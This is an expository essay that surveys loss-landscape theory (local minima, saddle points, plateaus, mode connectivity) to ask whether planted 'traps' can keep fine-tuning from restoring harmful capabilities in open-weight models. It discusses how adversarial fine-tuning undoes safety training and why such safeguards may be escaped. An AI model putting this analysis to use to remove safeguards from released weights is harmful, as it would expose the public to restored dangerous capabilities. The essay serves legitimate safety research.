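# Can the shape of the loss landscape keep fine-tuning from recovering harmful capabilities?

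## What would it mean to trap a capability in the loss landscape?

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a given set of data, so a lower loss is better. Each possible setting of the weights has a loss. Picturing these losses as heights over a space with one dimension for each weight gives a surface that researchers call the loss landscape.

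Training moves a model's weights toward lower loss. Several research groups have tried to use this fact to protect models whose weights anyone can download. Before release, the developer would move the weights to a trap, a point where the model still does well on ordinary tasks but from which further training on harmful data fails. Whether traps can work depends on how training moves the weights and on the shape of a large network's loss landscape.

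### How training moves the weights

Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent. The gradient of the loss L at weights θ, written ∇L(θ), points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η scales the step. In practice, each step uses the gradient on a small random batch of data, so its direction is somewhat noisy.

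The learning rate η has an upper limit because the slope changes during the step. Curvature is how fast the slope changes, and its largest value is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a loss that curves upward in every direction, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, show that a step lowers the loss if η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. For example, the one-dimensional loss L(x) = 50x² has a curvature of 100, so the limit is 0.02. A step moves x to (1 − 100η)x. With η = 0.01 the step lands at the bottom, while with η = 0.03 it lands at −2x, which quadruples the loss.

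Developers train a model in at least two phases. Pre-training starts from random weights and uses a very large general dataset, which for current language models means trillions of words and word fragments. Fine-tuning then continues from the pre-trained weights on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main choices open to whoever does the fine-tuning: whether to keep all the weights or reset the last layers to random values, which layers to update, which optimizer (the exact rule for the step) and learning rate to use, and how long to train.

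### Why released weights need a safeguard that survives training

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 and restored the previous version after outside testers found the update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Users can also switch off any filter that comes with the download.

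The only remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves, and fine-tuning changes the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo ordinary safety training. They conclude that a safeguard for an open-weight model has to survive adversarial fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning by someone who wants to remove the safeguard. A trap is one proposed safeguard of this kind.

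### Minima, saddle points, plateaus and basins

A local minimum is a point from which every small move raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. It need not be the lowest point of the landscape, and a "bad" local minimum is one where the loss is still high. A saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass, has some directions that lead down and others that lead up. The gradient is zero at both kinds of point, so plain gradient descent takes a step of length zero and stays where it is. After a small push, it moves the weights back toward a local minimum but can carry them away from a saddle point.

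A plateau is a region where the gradient is so small that training makes almost no progress. The gradient need not be zero anywhere on it. A basin is a connected region of weights with similar low loss. Researchers measure basins in different ways, most often by checking whether the loss rises along the straight line between two trained networks.

### The loss barrier

That check has a standard formula, which *Manifold Metric* (2024) takes from earlier work by Entezari and colleagues. Let A and B be the weights of two networks with the same architecture, and let t run from 0 to 1. The barrier between them is

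max over t of L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)]

The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a mixture of A and B. The bracket is the same mixture of the two networks' losses, so the formula gives the largest rise of the loss above a straight line between its values at A and B. When the barrier is zero, the networks are linearly connected. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that researchers usually also count networks as connected when the barrier is below the expected noise in the measured loss.

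The table shows two invented cases. In the left half, A and B are both good networks. In the right half, A does badly on the data in question and B does better.

| t | Loss, two good networks | Average of the ends | Rise | Loss, bad to better network | Average of the ends | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
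| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The barrier between the two good networks is 1.2, at the midpoint, where barriers usually peak. The other pair has a barrier of 0.4, even though the loss falls at every step from A to B and nothing on the line would block descent, because the formula measures the rise above the average of the ends, not above the starting point. A variant in Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), *BUMP*, subtracts the plain average of the two end losses from the highest loss on the line. This works for networks of about equal loss, the case it is meant for, but it would give the downhill line a barrier of 1.0. Most studies of barriers compare equally good networks, but a trapped model and a harmful one are not equally good on harmful data. For traps, it is therefore more useful to check whether the loss climbs above its value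 at the released weights.

Even if there is a barrier on the straight line between two trained networks, a curved path may go around it. Researchers use the term mode connectivity when a low-loss path of any shape joins two trained networks. The size of a barrier also depends partly on how far apart the networks are. For two nearby minima, *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) derives an approximation in which the barrier at the midpoint is about one eighth of the curvature along the line times the squared distance, so doubling the distance makes the barrier four times as high.

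### One set of weights, two landscapes

Loss is measured on a dataset, so whether there is a barrier between two sets of weights depends on the dataset too. The loss can stay constant along a line through weight space on one dataset and rise to a barrier along the same line on another. Even on one dataset, the choice of measure matters. In the experiments of *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), some mixtures of two networks had a lower loss than either network, while a bump in the loss along the same line coincided with a drop in accuracy.

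Two losses matter for a safeguard: the benign loss, measured on ordinary tasks, and the harmful loss, measured on data that shows the unwanted capability. Both can use the same prompts. For example, Nguyen and colleagues compute one loss, which they keep low, on safe responses to harmful requests, and another on harmful responses to those requests.

A trap needs weights where the benign loss is low, the harmful loss is high, and fine-tuning can't easily reduce the harmful loss. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gives an early illustration, with one loss landscape for a desired task, another for a harmful task, and the same two points marked on both. From the first point, gradient descent easily reaches the best solution to either task. From the second, it still reaches the best solution to the desired task, but on the harmful task it is likely to get stuck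 in a poor local minimum or at a saddle point. The developer's job is to find a point like the second and release the model with those weights.

The two requirements can conflict. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, study a simple case in which the attacker trains only a new final layer on top of fixed features. They call a model immunized if it meets three conditions:

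- the harmful task is much harder to learn from the released features than from the raw inputs;
- the other task is no harder to learn from the features than from the raw inputs;
- performance on the original task stays about as good as before.

"Harder" here means having a higher condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, because a high ratio tends to slow gradient descent. The tasks share the same features, so for linear models, if the two datasets vary most along the same directions in the same order, no choice of features can both maximise the ratio for the harmful task and minimise it for the benign one. A trap therefore requires some difference between the harmful and benign data.

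An attacker also faces constraints, but looser ones. Someone who wants a usable harmful model needs low benign loss only at the end of fine-tuning, so a barrier in the benign loss landscape does not by itself stop them.

### Four claims about resistance

People who say that a model resists harmful fine-tuning may mean any of four things:

- no downhill path leads from the released weights to low harmful loss;
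- a downhill path exists, but training does not find it;
- training finds the path, but slowly;
- the capability is absent from the weights.

The claim that no downhill path leads to a harmful capability is about the landscape and doesn't depend on the optimizer. It is very hard to establish because it covers every direction in a space of billions of dimensions and every curved route. A high barrier between the current model and one harmful model is little evidence for it. Even if the claim were true, it would stop only training methods that never increase the loss or jump across a barrier.

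A toy model shows how this claim differs from the weaker one that training misses the path. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) considers a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs abX for an input X of +1 or −1. The harmful task is to output X itself, so the harmful loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 the loss is ½ and the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves. But this point is a saddle, and the loss falls to zero as a and b increase together from 0 to 1. Gradient descent misses this path because it starts exactly at the saddle. Moving the weights to a = b = 0.01 is enough to start the descent, and with a learning rate of 1 the loss drops below 0.001 after seven steps.

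Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps until the expected harmful loss falls to a chosen threshold, or infinity if it never does. This puts slow progress and complete failure on one scale, though we cannot tell them apart in an experiment of limited length. A plateau slows training but does not stop it. Suppose the harmful loss is a bowl with curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Training is stable in the steep direction only if the learning rate is below 0.02, so each step removes less than 0.02% of the remaining distance in the flat direction. The weights eventually reach the minimum, but halving that distance takes about 3,500 steps.

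A small gradient does not mean that the model has nearly learned the harmful task, as Nguyen and colleagues show. If the loss curves upward everywhere, the gap to the lowest possible loss is between the squared gradient length divided by twice the largest curvature and the same quantity divided by twice the smallest. With a gradient of length 0.1 and curvatures between 0.001 and 10, the gap can be anything from 0.0005 to 5. A model can therefore be on a plateau where its loss on the harmful task is still far above the minimum. But a loss that curves upward everywhere has no bad local minima or saddle points, so such a plateau supports only the claim that fine-tuning would be slow to recover the capability.

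The absence of a capability is a property of what the weights contain, not of the shape of the loss landscape around them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, aim for absence by filtering hazardous material out of the pre-training data. They contrast this with safety fine-tuning, quoting a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over capabilities, and that a little further fine-tuning revives them. Tse and colleagues note that filtering is attractive because a user cannot reactivate what the model never learned. But a user may still be able to teach the model the capability, and absence alone does not make teaching slow. In the toy model, a = 0, b = 1 also gives an output of zero for every input, so the output carries no information about the right answer. Yet one step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to a = 1,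 b = 1, where the harmful loss is zero.

A failed fine-tuning run is compatible with all four claims. If another run from the same weights succeeds with a different optimizer or more steps, it rules out permanent confinement and gives an upper limit on the recovery time.

### What counts as success

Casper and colleagues observe that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A safeguard can therefore only make this harder. A natural goal is to make it so hard that an attacker, in the words of Henderson and colleagues, "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". Deng and colleagues adopt the same standard for SOPHON, a safeguard built as a trap. They count it as a partial success for the attacker if fine-tuning the protected model takes more effort than fine-tuning the original but less than starting from scratch.

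Henderson and colleagues turn the standard into two measurements. When harmful data are scarce, one fixes the number of examples and compares performance:

data advantage = best performance from the released weights − best performance from random weights

When data are plentiful, one fixes the performance and compares the computing cost:

compute advantage = cost from random weights − cost from the released weights

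A safeguard succeeds when the advantage is zero or negative. The word "best" matters in these definitions because the attacker may try many learning rates and procedures and keep whichever works. A safeguard has failed if it defeats nine procedures but a tenth easily recovers the capability.

The standard measures how much training the released weights save, not how hard the harmful task is. Henderson and colleagues saw this difference in their own test task, which was to identify the gender of the person in a short biography. A randomly initialised model learned it to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so a pre-trained model had almost no advantage for a safeguard to remove. They therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" to make the task hard enough to be worth blocking. When a task needs a capable language model, the standard is very hard to meet, because starting from scratch then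 includes pre-training.

Many studies report only the number of training steps that a safeguard withstands. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines resistance this way and excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. It also distinguishes accidental misuse, where any slowing helps, from determined attackers with skill and a budget. Step counts can make a safeguard look stronger against determined attackers than it is, because thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out.

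Tse and colleagues sort the users of open weights into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that one of the stronger groups can remove a safeguard and publish the modified model for everyone else to download. The comparison with training from scratch should therefore be based on the resources needed for one successful run by the most capable attacker the developer expects.

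## Do bad local minima and saddle points stop gradient descent?

A trap requires a place in the harmful loss landscape where the loss is high and gradient descent stops making progress. Mathematicians have studied such places since the 1980s, mostly to explain why they cause so little trouble when networks train from random weights. Results about what usually happens from random weights have little bearing here, because a developer setting a trap would choose the starting weights deliberately. But a theorem that holds for all weights can rule out traps in the networks it covers.

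### Are bad minima rare in large networks?

At a local minimum, the loss does not curve downward in any direction. If a coin toss decided whether the loss curved up or down in each of 100 directions, only about one in 10³⁰ points with zero gradient would be a minimum, and nearly all the rest would be saddles. Real curvatures are not independent coin tosses, but Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion from a more detailed model in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*.

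"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" analyzes networks of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a sum over the active paths from the inputs to the output, where each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it. Under simplifying assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already counted the critical points of that model. In large networks of this kind, the lowest minima lie in a band just above the best possible loss, and the number of minima above the band shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

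The simplifications are large. Choromanska and colleagues assume that:

- every path receives its own independent random input, although real paths share inputs;
- paths switch on at random, whatever the input is;
- many weights are redundant, and the distinct ones are spread evenly over the network;
- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis beyond ReLUs but still describes the original assumptions as "very strong". *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) points out that these assumptions have the odd consequence that the loss does not depend on the target outputs. A trap depends on a difference between harmful and benign data, and a model of the loss that does not depend on the correct answers cannot represent that difference well.

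Kawaguchi's own theorem needs fewer assumptions but covers a simpler network, the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear units in between. The two-weight network with output abX is the smallest example. Kawaguchi proved that, for the squared loss and under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the claim about minima to any convex, differentiable loss, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

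These theorems hold at every setting of the weights, so nobody can plant a bad minimum in such a network. But a linear network can compute only linear functions. Kawaguchi extends the result to ReLU networks by again assuming that the paths switch on independently of the input, which makes the averaged network linear.

### Wide networks have no bad basins

*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) gives a stronger result for nonlinear networks. It applies to fully connected networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. The activation function can be any continuous function, but the loss must be convex in the network's output and no two inputs can be identical. Under these conditions, an arbitrarily small change to any starting weights can reach a point from which a strictly downhill path leads to a global minimum.

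The proof relies mainly on the last layer. Each of the N training examples produces a vector of hidden outputs. If these N vectors are linearly independent, the final layer can turn them into any N answers, and the loss is convex in the final layer's weights. Changing only those weights can therefore lower the loss steadily as far as it can go. If the vectors are not independent, a small change to the weights usually makes them independent, and the proof covers the exceptions.

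If a network's first hidden layer is wide enough, all the weights with loss below any given value form one connected region, so the landscape has only one valley. This rules out a bad basin, meaning a region of high loss surrounded by higher loss, whether the starting weights are random or chosen to resist training. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proves a related result in which any hidden layer can be the wide one, under further conditions on the activation function.

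The width condition is hard for a language model to meet because each predicted token (a word or word fragment) counts as an example. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, represents each position in a text by 4,096 numbers before its final layer. By the same reasoning, retraining only the final layer could fit up to 4,096 tokens if their vectors are independent, or about 20 responses of 200 tokens each. Fitting 20 responses falls far short of recovering a capability, and the theorem doesn't cover larger fine-tuning datasets. The guarantee can fail below the threshold. Li and colleagues show that with one fewer unit than examples, some target outputs create a strict local minimum that is not global.

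### Bad minima do exist

Ding, Li and Sun (2019) proved in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* that bad local minima can exist in networks of any width and depth. For smooth activation functions, they had to choose the target outputs specially, but for functions that are constant over some interval, such as the ReLU, bad minima exist for almost any data. With one or two training examples, the networks they study have no bad minima for a wide class of activation functions. With three or more, bad minima exist for almost every nonlinear activation.

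This result is compatible with the theorem on wide networks because a local minimum can be flat. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviews both results. For example, a single ReLU with weight w and loss (1 − ReLU(w))² has output 0 and loss 1 for every negative w. The point w = −1 is a local minimum because small moves leave the loss unchanged, and plain gradient descent stays there because the gradient is zero. But the weight could reach the global minimum without the loss ever rising, since the loss is constant as w increases to 0 and then falls to zero at w = 1.

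A developer could plant a minimum of this type in a small network. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) gives a construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and fixed output weights. With the constructed weights, every unit is off for at least half of the training examples, and the network classifies the rest correctly with a safe margin. The loss is then above one half and the gradient is exactly zero. If the first group were harmful requests and the rest ordinary ones, gradient descent would be stuck at weights that handle only the ordinary requests.

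This is hard to reproduce in a language model for several reasons. Many current models use smooth activation functions, which have no stretch where the gradient is exactly zero. Their layers also have connections that carry information past units that are off. Size matters too, even in the simple setting. In one example from the same work, a small network very probably ends in a bad minimum, while a large one very probably reaches a global minimum.

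Some bad local minima can trap gradient descent. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives an example with the target ½x₁⁴ + ½x₃⁴ and a network of two units that each compute a fourth power. One unit matches x₃, but the other responds to x₂, which the target does not depend on. With the weights kept at a fixed scale, every small change raises the loss, even though the network could represent the target exactly.

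Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often training ends in bad local minima. They trained a network of n ReLUs, from random starting weights, to match the outputs of a network of k ReLUs with perpendicular weight vectors. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of k and n and verified by computer that the end points lay next to true local minima.

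| Units in the target network (k) | Runs ending in a bad minimum, n = k | n = k + 1 | n = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

With 20 units in each network, 94% of runs ended in a bad minimum, but the average loss at these minima was only 0.033. Predicting the average target every time would give a loss of about 3.4. Training had therefore removed about 99% of that loss, so these minima did little to prevent learning.

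*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two units turns several infinite families of bad local minima into saddle points. Anyone who holds a model's weights can add units to it, so a barrier of high loss meant to trap fine-tuning near the released weights may not survive in the larger network. More data is less certain to remove bad minima, because *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) shows that they can exist even in the generalization error, the loss on all the data the network might be given.

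### A planted start that spoils what training learns

The closest experiment to a planted trap in a standard network is in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019). Liu and colleagues first trained image classifiers on randomly labelled copies of the training images, then continued from those weights with the correct labels. The networks fitted the correct labels perfectly, and about as fast as from a random start, so they weren't stuck in a bad minimum of the training loss. But they did badly on new images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet18 reached 56.0% test accuracy, compared with 84.8% from a random start.

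The weights had moved only about a fifth of their length from the planted start, so training had found a nearby solution that kept much of the original disorder. This would be useful for a safeguard, because a model could fit the harmful examples and still fail on new harmful requests. But the effect depended on a bare form of training. With routine random crops and flips of the images and a routine penalty on large weights, test accuracy was 94.2% from the planted start and 94.7% from a random one. Momentum alone, which carries part of each step into the next, reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

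### Slow descents that look like minima

A run that appears stuck may still be going downhill. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found long channels along which the loss falls extremely slowly while some weights grow without limit. In the simplest case, two hidden units come to have nearly the same input weights, and their output weights grow in opposite directions. Together they compute something close to

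a · [σ(u + ε) − σ(u − ε)] / (2ε)

where σ is the activation function, u is the shared input and ε is half the small remaining difference. As ε shrinks, the output weights ±a/(2ε) go to infinity, but the sum of the two terms approaches aσ′(u), a multiple of the slope of σ. The pair gains a function that two ordinary units can't compute exactly, and the loss keeps improving by tiny amounts.

Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks on artificial regression problems from standard random starts, and a substantial share of the runs entered such channels. The end points look like ordinary flat minima unless checked closely. Their losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so the channels did not keep the loss unusually high.

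Flat stretches of true local minima also appeared when two units duplicated each other. In networks with one to five hidden units and no bias terms (constants each unit adds to its input), 10% to 30% of runs stopped on one of these stretches. Adding bias terms removed almost all of these stretches.

### Are bad minima too hard to find?

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues reject bad local minima as a way to resist fine-tuning. They argue that such minima are rare and may not exist, that finding them is computationally intractable, and that training with added random noise can escape them. They cite Choromanska and colleagues, and later work by Baskerville and colleagues, for the claim that these minima are rare.

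The rarity of bad local minima is weak evidence that a developer couldn't trap fine-tuning in one. It explains why training from random weights seldom ends in a bad minimum, but a developer building a trap needs only one. The result also rests on a model of the loss that leaves out the correct answers.

They cite several works on intractability, including *How to trap a gradient flow* (Bubeck and Mikulincer, 2020). That paper is about finding a stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero, not creating one. The "trap" is a region that shrinks during the search. The algorithm measures the loss at points on the region's boundary. If none of these losses is sufficiently lower than the loss at a point inside, a path of steepest descent from that point must meet a stationary point before it can leave the region. The algorithm then continues with a smaller region.

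The bounds also don't make the search intractable. As Bubeck and Mikulincer note, ordinary gradient descent brings the gradient of a smooth, bounded function below a length ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², however many weights there are. No method has a better worst-case rate when there are many weights. When there are fewer, Bubeck and Mikulincer's methods need fewer measurements.

*The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023), which Rosati and colleagues also cite, proves that finding a stationary point is complete for PLS. PLS is a class of local search problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient general algorithm, where "efficient" means that the running time grows polynomially with the number of digits of precision. Going from ε = 0.001 to ε = 0.000001 doubles the number of digits but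 multiplies the step count of gradient descent by a million. The proof uses specially built functions whose stationary points encode the answers to a combinatorial puzzle.

Related results have the same scope. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) classifies how hard it is to find a point in a bounded region where gradient descent stops. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) studies the search when an algorithm can make many measurements in parallel. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that finding local optima is hard for training objectives used in practice, which teach a model to place similar items close together.

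These results all concern finding some stationary point of a given function in the worst case. They apply to good minima as much as to bad ones, and training still routinely reaches low losses. Planting a bad minimum is a different problem, because the developer chooses the weights. It can be easy in small networks. The construction with inactive ReLUs gives a bad minimum explicitly, and gradient descent reached bad minima in most of Safran and Shamir's runs at the larger sizes. Nobody has shown how to plant a minimum with low loss on benign data and high loss on harmful data in a large language model, but the theorems that Rosati and colleagues cite do not prove it impossible.

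Other work better supports their conclusion that developers should not rely on bad minima. Wide networks have no bad basins when the dataset is small enough, and adding units can turn bad minima into saddle points. A developer would also struggle to verify that a minimum traps fine-tuning. One way to prove this is to check that the harmful loss is higher than at the released weights everywhere on a closed boundary around them. But even with only ten measurements per direction, a model with 100 weights would require checking about 10⁹⁹ points.

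### How gradient descent leaves a saddle point

If no bad minimum is available, a developer might instead place the weights at or near a saddle point. How long this delays training depends on the type of saddle. A strict saddle has a direction in which the loss curves downward, meaning the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The toy loss ½(ab − 1)² has a strict saddle at a = b = 0, where the curvature is −1 along the direction in which a and b increase equally.

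In 2016, Lee, Simchowitz, Jordan and Recht proved that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough. This is because the starting points that lead to the saddle form a set with no volume. In the toy model, they form the line b = −a, and a random point has no chance of landing exactly on a line. A developer can choose a point on that line, but if anyone then moves the weights slightly off it, gradient descent can reduce the loss again.

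The distance from the saddle has surprisingly little effect on the escape time. With curvature −1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the displacement along the downhill direction by 1.01. Starting 0.000001 from the saddle, the displacement after n steps is 0.000001 × 1.01ⁿ. If the curvature stays the same, it reaches 1 when

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,389

Starting a million times closer only doubles this to about 2,777 steps.

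A series of saddles can delay gradient descent much longer than a single saddle. Du, Jin and colleagues showed in 2017 that, without added noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The delay builds up because the weights can approach the next saddle while they are leaving the current one. Suppose that during the 1,389 steps above, the loss has curvature +2 in the direction that will later lead away from the second saddle. Each step shrinks the displacement in that direction by 2%, so it falls from 1 to about 6 × 10⁻¹³. Escaping the second saddle then takes about 2,820 steps. If the pattern repeats, each escape takes about twice as long as the one before, and the twentieth takes nearly a billion steps.

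A little noise prevents this slowdown. Also in 2017, Jin and colleagues proved that gradient descent with occasional small random pushes escapes strict saddles efficiently, and that the number of steps depends only weakly on the number of weights. In the example, pushes that keep every displacement at 0.000001 or more would limit each escape to about 1,389 steps, or roughly 28,000 for all twenty. Fine-tuning normally uses random batches of data, which already supply some noise.

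These guarantees fail when the saddle is not strict. Kawaguchi proved that linear networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles where no direction curves downward. A simple example has three weights instead of two, with the loss ½(abc − 1)². All the second derivatives are zero when the weights are zero, and when the weights share a small value x, the loss is only about x³ lower than at zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step changes x by about 0.01x². Reaching x = 0.5 takes about 100 million steps from x = 0.000001, but only about 800 from x = 0.1. A flat saddle can therefore delay training for a very long time, but in this example moving the weights to 0.1 removes nearly all of the delay.

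### Plateaus that come from the task

Some tasks produce flat landscapes wherever training starts. The standard example is parity, where the task is to tell whether a hidden subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah explained why gradient methods fail on it. For the squared loss, the gradient has a part that depends only on the network and a part that depends on the hidden subset. The 2ⁿ possible subsets have parity functions that are uncorrelated with one another. The squared correlations between these functions and the network's sensitivity to any one weight add up to a limited total, so that sensitivity can't correlate strongly with many of the functions at once.

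The squared size of the informative part, averaged over the possible subsets, is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ of the mean squared sensitivity. For 30 bits, the informative part is typically no more than about 1/33,000 of the sensitivity's usual size, and for 100 bits it is less than 10⁻¹⁵ of that size. Noise from random batches or rounding hides it. This bound holds at every setting of the weights, so the plateau comes from the task and not from a specially chosen starting point.

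Parity also shows that gradient descent can fail on a landscape without bad minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in a tree of multiplications and can represent parity exactly. It proves that, for any target such a network can represent, every imperfect setting of the weights has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. It also proves that every local minimum is global among weights that represent their function as compactly as possible. Yet gradient descent cannot learn parities in a number of steps polynomial in n.

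Furman and colleagues identify very flat saddles as a possible cause. When the target is the parity of n bits, there is a "halfway learned" point where the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1) within a small distance r. For 32 bits and r = 0.1, that power of r equals 10⁻¹⁷, compared with 10⁻² for a strict saddle. They conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddles.

A developer cannot easily make harmful fine-tuning hard in this way. The model usually learned the harmful capabilities by gradient descent during pre-training, so the task was not as flat as parity, at least from random weights. The parity bound is also an average over all possible hidden subsets, and a network that already contains most of the solution for one subset can have a useful gradient. A developer would have to move the weights to a comparable plateau and keep fine-tuning from escaping it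 through features that the harmful task shares with ordinary tasks.

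## Are trained networks really separated by barriers?

In 2018, two groups found curved paths of low loss between networks trained from different random weights, and later groups found similar paths between image generators and between language models. The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a high loss barrier, which researchers had long taken as a sign that each training run ends in its own isolated valley. If valleys were isolated, a developer might protect a model by moving it to one that contains no harmful solution. The curved paths show that a barrier on a straight line is weak evidence that such a valley would trap the model. They are also weaker evidence against traps than they may seem, because the people who found them knew both endpoints.

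### Low-loss curves between image classifiers

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, searched for a curve as follows:

1. Train two networks from different random weights. Their final weights, A and B, are the fixed ends of the curve.
2. Add a third set of weights, C, which bends the curve. The network at position t on the curve has weights (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B, which gives A at t = 0 and B at t = 1.
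3. Pick a random t and measure the loss of the network at that position on a batch of training data.
4. Change C by one gradient step to reduce this loss, then return to step 3.

The search lowers the average loss over the curve. Garipov and colleagues then measured the loss and error at 121 positions on both the curve and the straight line. The table gives the highest values, with those of the weaker end network for comparison. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

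| Network and data | Training loss: ends | Line | Curve | Test error: ends | Line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 2.61 | 0.02 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.20 | 0.04 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.10 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

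The worst networks on the straight lines were about as bad as untrained ones, which have a loss of about 2.3 with ten classes and 4.6 with 100. On the curves, the test error never rose more than two percentage points above the error at the ends. The method also worked on a small recurrent network that predicts the next word. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error that grows exponentially with the loss. The network's perplexity reached 616 on the line and 84 on the curve, compared with 79 at the ends.

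Different curves can join the same two networks. Garipov and colleagues connected a pair of VGG-16 networks twice, each time with two straight segments that met at a bend. The two bends were 29.6 apart in weight space, while the networks were 50 apart.

### Bending a chain of networks

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained ones. Each step moved these networks downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so they could not slide along it to the ends. The method kept them evenly spaced and added more wherever the loss between two neighbours was too high.

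Draxler and colleagues connected ten trained networks of each type by paths. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss rose from 0.016 at the ends of a path to 0.032 at its highest point, and the test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. In an ordinary training run, the loss first fell below 0.032 about three quarters of the way through. The loss rose more on CIFAR-100, from 0.35 to 0.54.

They suggest that spare capacity makes these paths possible, and illustrate this with a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The standard solution uses two hidden units, and swapping their roles gives a second solution. Any path between the two solutions passes through networks that misclassify at least one input. A third hidden unit can stand in for one of the others while they swap roles, so the loss stays flat along the path.

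### How reliable are the searches?

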